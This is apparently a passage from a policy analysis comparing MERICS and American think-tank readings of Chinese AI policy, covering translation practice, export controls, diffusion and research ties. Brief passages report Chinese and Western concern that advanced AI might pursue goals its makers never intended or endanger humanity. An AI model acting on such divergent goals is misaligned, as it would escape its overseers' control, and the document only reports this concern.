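Reliance on newsletters and translations can leave almost no trace in a paper's notes. Note 79 cites an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the web address still carries a tag from an email sent through Substack, a newsletter service. Somebody at MERICS probably found the article in a newsletter, but the note doesn't credit it and the tag doesn't identify it. Analysts can also read a translation first and then cite the original, as scholars are taught to do. The 24 Chinese notes therefore show that the authors went to Chinese pages, but not that they found those pages without help.

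MERICS also helps others follow Chinese debates. With Trier University, it runs China Spektrum, a project on discussions among Chinese experts and the wider public. Its analysts have written introductions to translations in Sinification, a newsletter run by their former colleague Thomas des Garets Geddes. Sinification translates Chinese scholars and commentators, while CSET and DigiChina concentrate on policy documents. This work probably influences what Western analysts read more than what they cite, because they can use a newsletter to find the Chinese original without citing the newsletter itself.

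### Harder access, easier translation

All of these groups save copies of Chinese pages, because the originals may vanish or stop loading for readers abroad. CSET archived the Politburo summary, and MERICS archived every Chinese source in its 2025 report. *Embodied AI* is less thorough, and about half a dozen of its notes link to live Chinese pages.

An archive can only preserve pages that someone was able to open. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic work, cut off many foreign institutions from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Dohmen's testimony includes a chart of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' publications that relies on CNKI and ends in 2021. As such material gets harder to collect, groups that already have a lot of it become more useful to others, and CSET is better placed in this respect than MERICS.

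Translation has become much easier. Sinocism, an American newsletter on China, published its own English version of Xi's Shanghai speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), with the credit "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com". Claude is an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The Chinese text follows each English paragraph, so readers can check the translation.

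Sinocism's translation is more grammatical than the official version, and 安全 has again changed from "security" to "safety." The government's translators have Xi ask, "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" Sinocism has him ask, "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?"

At least one translation choice is also misleading. Xi said that AI should promote 共同繁荣, which the official translators render as "shared prosperity". Sinocism translates this as "common prosperity", the usual English name for a different phrase, 共同富裕, Xi's programme for reducing inequality inside China. A reader who knows the programme might think Xi was recommending it to the rest of the world. Each word is a defensible translation on its own, which makes the problem easy to miss, and the human editor kept the phrase.

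An analyst who reads Chinese can catch a mistake in a machine translation in seconds by checking the original. Machine drafts therefore save MERICS, CSET and DigiChina work, and the three will probably borrow fewer whole translations from one another, but CSET's publication data will be harder to replace.

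## Where MERICS and US analysts agree and differ

MERICS and American analysts read many of the same Chinese speeches and plans. MERICS analysts' interpretations usually fall within the range of American opinion, and individuals disagree more than institutes do. MERICS and the Americans differ more in their advice, because they write for different readers.

### Does Beijing fear losing control of AI?

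In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi warned about AI and "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's Forum that this was his first known use of the phrase for AI specifically, although he had raised the same danger for future technologies at a Politburo session in January. She still doubted that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Chinese officials have wanted "controllable" AI for years, and they can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She also mentioned an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal. If it was a guide, she thought, the Party was more concerned with preserving human judgement and power than with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

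In the same Forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list. This time Xi gave it prominence, and he had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but that China needs foreign audiences to trust it now that its models are close to the best American ones.

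The official commentary Xinhua published on the day of the speech partly supports each of them. It lists awareness of risk as the second of four points from Xi's speech, which fits Lu's view. But it never uses the phrase "loss of control", which Xinhua would probably have repeated if Beijing had wanted to announce a new fear. The early-warning system that Lu singled out wasn't new either, since Xi had called for one at the April 2025 Politburo session.

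Lu also conceded that the shift might be opportunistic, and that China still requires little of the companies that build the underlying models. Lu's view is therefore fairly close to Arcesati's. Two analysts at American institutions disagreed more sharply about the April 2025 session. In DigiChina's Forum on it, Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The official summary did not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Even the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, was an "old-school" computer vision researcher.

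Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called the same summary Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Xi had spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and listed specific measures against them. Singer also thought that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" came from international statements by AI safety scientists. He and Toner can both be right about the text, since Toner was looking at what Xi had left out and Singer at what he had included. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, took a position between the two. They found a whole paragraph on safety unusual for such a document, but thought Xi was mostly repeating old priorities with more emphasis.

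The most alarming Chinese text came in November 2026, when an essay in the theory journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might form aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and even endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie thought that no outlet of such authority had gone further on existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

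That caution seems reasonable, because Party publications don't all take the same line. In June Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, that panic about machines replacing humans came from not understanding the technology, and that AI was a tool with no consciousness. MERICS doesn't seem to have published an interpretation of the November essay. Arcesati's doubts date from July, and she may have changed her mind.

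Lu's advice is to discuss safety in the planned dialogue between the United States and China, as one of the few areas where their interests may overlap. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American organisation, went to the Shanghai conference and came back less hopeful about that subject. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that people close to the Chinese regulators understood "safety" as security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. (His co-author Paul Triolo met a leading safety researcher there who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".)

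Graylin therefore wants Washington to start with the misuse of AI for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. He also proposes a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which the two sides signed while expecting to remain adversaries. His reading of China is close to Arcesati's, but he ends with a negotiating agenda for Washington, while she ends by suggesting that readers watch whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or just tighter regulation.

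### A race to general intelligence, or AI in every factory?

Many Western analysts think Beijing cares most about diffusion, getting AI into ordinary use in factories, offices and laboratories. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment from early 2026, Arcesati contrasts this with the billions the United States is spending on "the quest for superintelligence". China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati treats these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort, because they are impractical for managing policy.

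Kristy Loke had made much the same argument in the April 2025 Forum. She wrote that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States through adoption, and that the government had chosen not to concentrate key resources on a few handpicked AGI champions. *China Is Running Multiple AI Races* (Chan 2026), written for the Brookings Institution in Washington, describes Chinese companies as racing for efficiency, adoption and integration with the physical world. Marielle Düh reached a similar view in *Beyond the Race*, in the Green European Journal. This reading is not specific to MERICS or to European analysts.

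Triolo made the best case in the 2025 Forum that the United States and China are in an AI race. He argued that China's leaders probably regard falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and increasingly believe that the United States wants to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage. He saw Xi's demand for Chinese chips and basic software as a direct response, and concluded that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". The race he describes is mostly defensive, with China trying to get out of reach of American controls. MERICS sometimes uses the same language. Its July 2025 report opens with a "race for supremacy" between the two countries.

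An emphasis on diffusion doesn't mean China is avoiding AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor in 2025, thought policymakers tacitly supported it as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Chinese laboratories told Graylin that AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work", and that it was one long-term goal among several. By November 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Analysts disagree partly because they sometimes use "China" to mean the state and sometimes the companies.

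An essay in the American policy journal American Affairs suggests that China may sincerely have chosen diffusion rather than settled for it. MERICS thought in 2025 that both explanations were true, because the government wanted AI in manufacturing, medicine and education anyway, and developers were short of advanced chips. The start-up 01.AI announced that it would stop training new models and build on DeepSeek's, and Baichuan turned to medicine.

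Yang admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, but argues that the blockade could free it from the Western habit of simply adding more computing power and electricity. If the shortage pushed China towards applications, selling it more chips should push some of its companies back towards the frontier, but if China would have chosen applications anyway, American export policy will have less influence on what it builds.

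MERICS's analysts stand out more for how strongly they doubt that diffusion will pay off. Arcesati notes that participating local governments are short of cash and that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She would judge the policy by output per worker, not the number of robots. MERICS's April 2026 robotics report put the price of Chinese humanoid robots at more than double what would make them commercially viable, and described most as limited to narrow tasks and site-specific trials. It also found that Beijing considers diffusion worth the risk to jobs. The manufacturer Unitree told Graylin that it expects its costs to fall by about 80 percent over time, which would be more than enough to close the price gap. Graylin thinks Washington underestimates China's advantage in robot hardware, though he agrees that software is the real constraint.

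US analysts present the same facts as a warning about strategic competition, while MERICS presents them as a warning about European industry. In its robotics report, MERICS warns European firms that they could face a repeat of the contest over electric cars. Its July 2025 report advises Europe to use its industrial data to train smaller, specialised models rather than spend heavily on a complete AI industry of its own. This resembles China's emphasis on applications, though MERICS doubts that China will get its money's worth. The two positions are compatible if Europe spends less and chooses better, but that is a lot to assume. MERICS also concedes that companies with plenty of chips will keep releasing the best general-purpose models, which is the strongest argument for the American approach.

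### Do export controls work, and for whom?

MERICS's July 2025 report contains good evidence that the controls hurt. SMIC was then the only company in China able to make advanced 7-nanometre chips, and Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of its capacity. Huawei's newer AI chip was two older ones packaged together, and DeepSeek had considered it inadequate for training. Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while the American company Nvidia sold China more than a million H20 chips, which it had weakened to comply with the controls.

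The shortage also affected people who only wanted to use a model. In February 2025 testers tried DeepSeek's R1 model on 18 Chinese platforms and got slow answers, incomplete answers or none. The best performers were two American companies, Perplexity and together.ai. MERICS took this as a sign of how much access to the best chips matters, although some platforms may simply have been overwhelmed by demand.

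But the controls also strengthened Beijing's belief that depending on American technology is dangerous, and they had gaps. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type that Washington didn't ban until October 2023. MERICS concluded that the controls "are not perfect firewalls" but didn't say whether the United States should have imposed them.

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20. American critics said this would strengthen China's military and its companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, argued that selling older chips would earn money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. Arcesati rejects the argument about dependence. She expects Beijing to allow foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei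 catches up, and to keep subsidising its own chipmakers.

CSET published much the same conclusion. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, went through Chinese commentary on whether to buy the H200. The case for buying was simple: Chinese companies have engineers and ideas, and lack computing power. The case against had several parts. Washington had stopped sales of the H20 without warning in April 2025 and could do it again. Imported chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed them. The Chinese authorities suspected back doors in Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia denied. And developers who wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would find it expensive to leave. Wang and Delach, who are student analysts, found that the most authoritative commentators worried more about dependence than about speed. (They date one interview about the H200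 to July 2025, five months before the chip's approval. It was probably about the H20.)

Analysts in Berlin and at CSET agree on this point, against Nvidia's chief executive and a White House adviser. The difference in emphasis is bigger within MERICS. Beijing approved orders of about 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent because leading developers still needed Nvidia to keep up. Wendy Chang, in MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, calls the purchases "a reality check" for Beijing's AI chip ambitions. Arcesati stresses that Beijing hasn't changed its goal, while Chang stresses that it is still a long way from reaching it. They don't contradict each other, but a politician who had read only Chang would probably have a higher opinion of the controls than one who had read only Arcesati.

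Chang's point is also relevant to whether China chose diffusion. The three companies that Beijing allowed to order first were all building large general-purpose models. A lack of chips therefore probably explains at least some of China's restraint at the frontier.

Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that, as of July 2026, Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware that they accessed through partners abroad. Supporters of the controls see this gap as the intended result. They can also cite congressional projections that China won't match the H200 with its own chips until 2028 as evidence that the controls are delaying China. Critics reply that China is learning to work around the controls by training models offshore, writing more efficient software and linking weaker chips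 together, up to 8,192 of them in Huawei's newest system. They add that China will keep these skills even if a later American government drops the controls.

American analysts disagree about both policy and who is likely to be harmed. Graylin thinks the controls impose costs but that tightening them further would achieve less and less. He suggests that Washington take a few harmless Chinese firms off its blacklists as an experiment. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips and asked whether American customers would get fewer as a result.

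MERICS also warns in its 2025 report that relying on American hardware could expose Europe to shortages or even coercion. Switching to Huawei's chips would be difficult too, because they might be insecure and using them might break American rules. This is the clearest case where an analyst's location makes a difference. American analysts can judge export controls by how well they work, but Europeans have to consider that the controls could be used against them.

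MERICS is less forthcoming about Europe's own controls. The report lists Dutch restrictions on chipmaking equipment, along with American and Japanese ones, among the main things holding back China's chipmakers, so a European government has some influence over their progress. But in its policy options, MERICS doesn't say whether the Dutch should tighten or relax the restrictions. It recommends only that Europe "leverage its niches" in the chip supply chain, which could mean either.

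### Should research ties continue?

In a 2023 study of European-Chinese collaboration in AI, MERICS counted nearly 37,000 joint papers between 2017 and 2022. The figure predates DeepSeek and most of the American chip controls, but it shows how much collaboration there was to lose. In 2025 MERICS judged that complete self-reliance was hardly feasible or desirable for China, because AI research thrives on cooperation across borders. It found collaboration between China and the United States resilient, though no longer growing as fast as before 2020.

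The best argument for cutting back on research collaboration with China is that a European university can't control what its partners do with joint results, a risk that both CSET and MERICS have studied. The best argument for continuing rests partly on CSET data, cited by MERICS, showing that China made much of its gain on the United States without American co-authors. If the same is true of Europeans, ending collaboration would slow China only a little, and European researchers would lose access to a leading producer of AI research. Supporters of restrictions can answer that citations are a poor measure of military value, and that a few sensitive projects could matter more than thousands of ordinary papers.

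MERICS is therefore selective about cooperation, and its China Tech Observatory assumes that some still makes sense. Graylin, the American, is more enthusiastic, at least about medicine. A Chinese company told him that it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. He knows of nothing comparable in the United States or the EU, and proposes an international pool of health data so that researchers can check their models on patients in several countries. MERICS's analysts would probably be warier of this, since they remind European regulators that Chinese AI developers must obey the Party's demands on national security and censorship.

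Beijing itself may also limit the ties. In 2025 MERICS noted reports that some DeepSeek employees weren't free to travel, and warned that China's support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, might not last. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's most capable models. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China took Xi's speech that month as a sign that China wasn't ready to give up open source, partly because open source could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But she expected stricter rules on what companies may release. Arcesati couldn't tell whether any restrictions would come from concern about safety or from fear of losing know-how.
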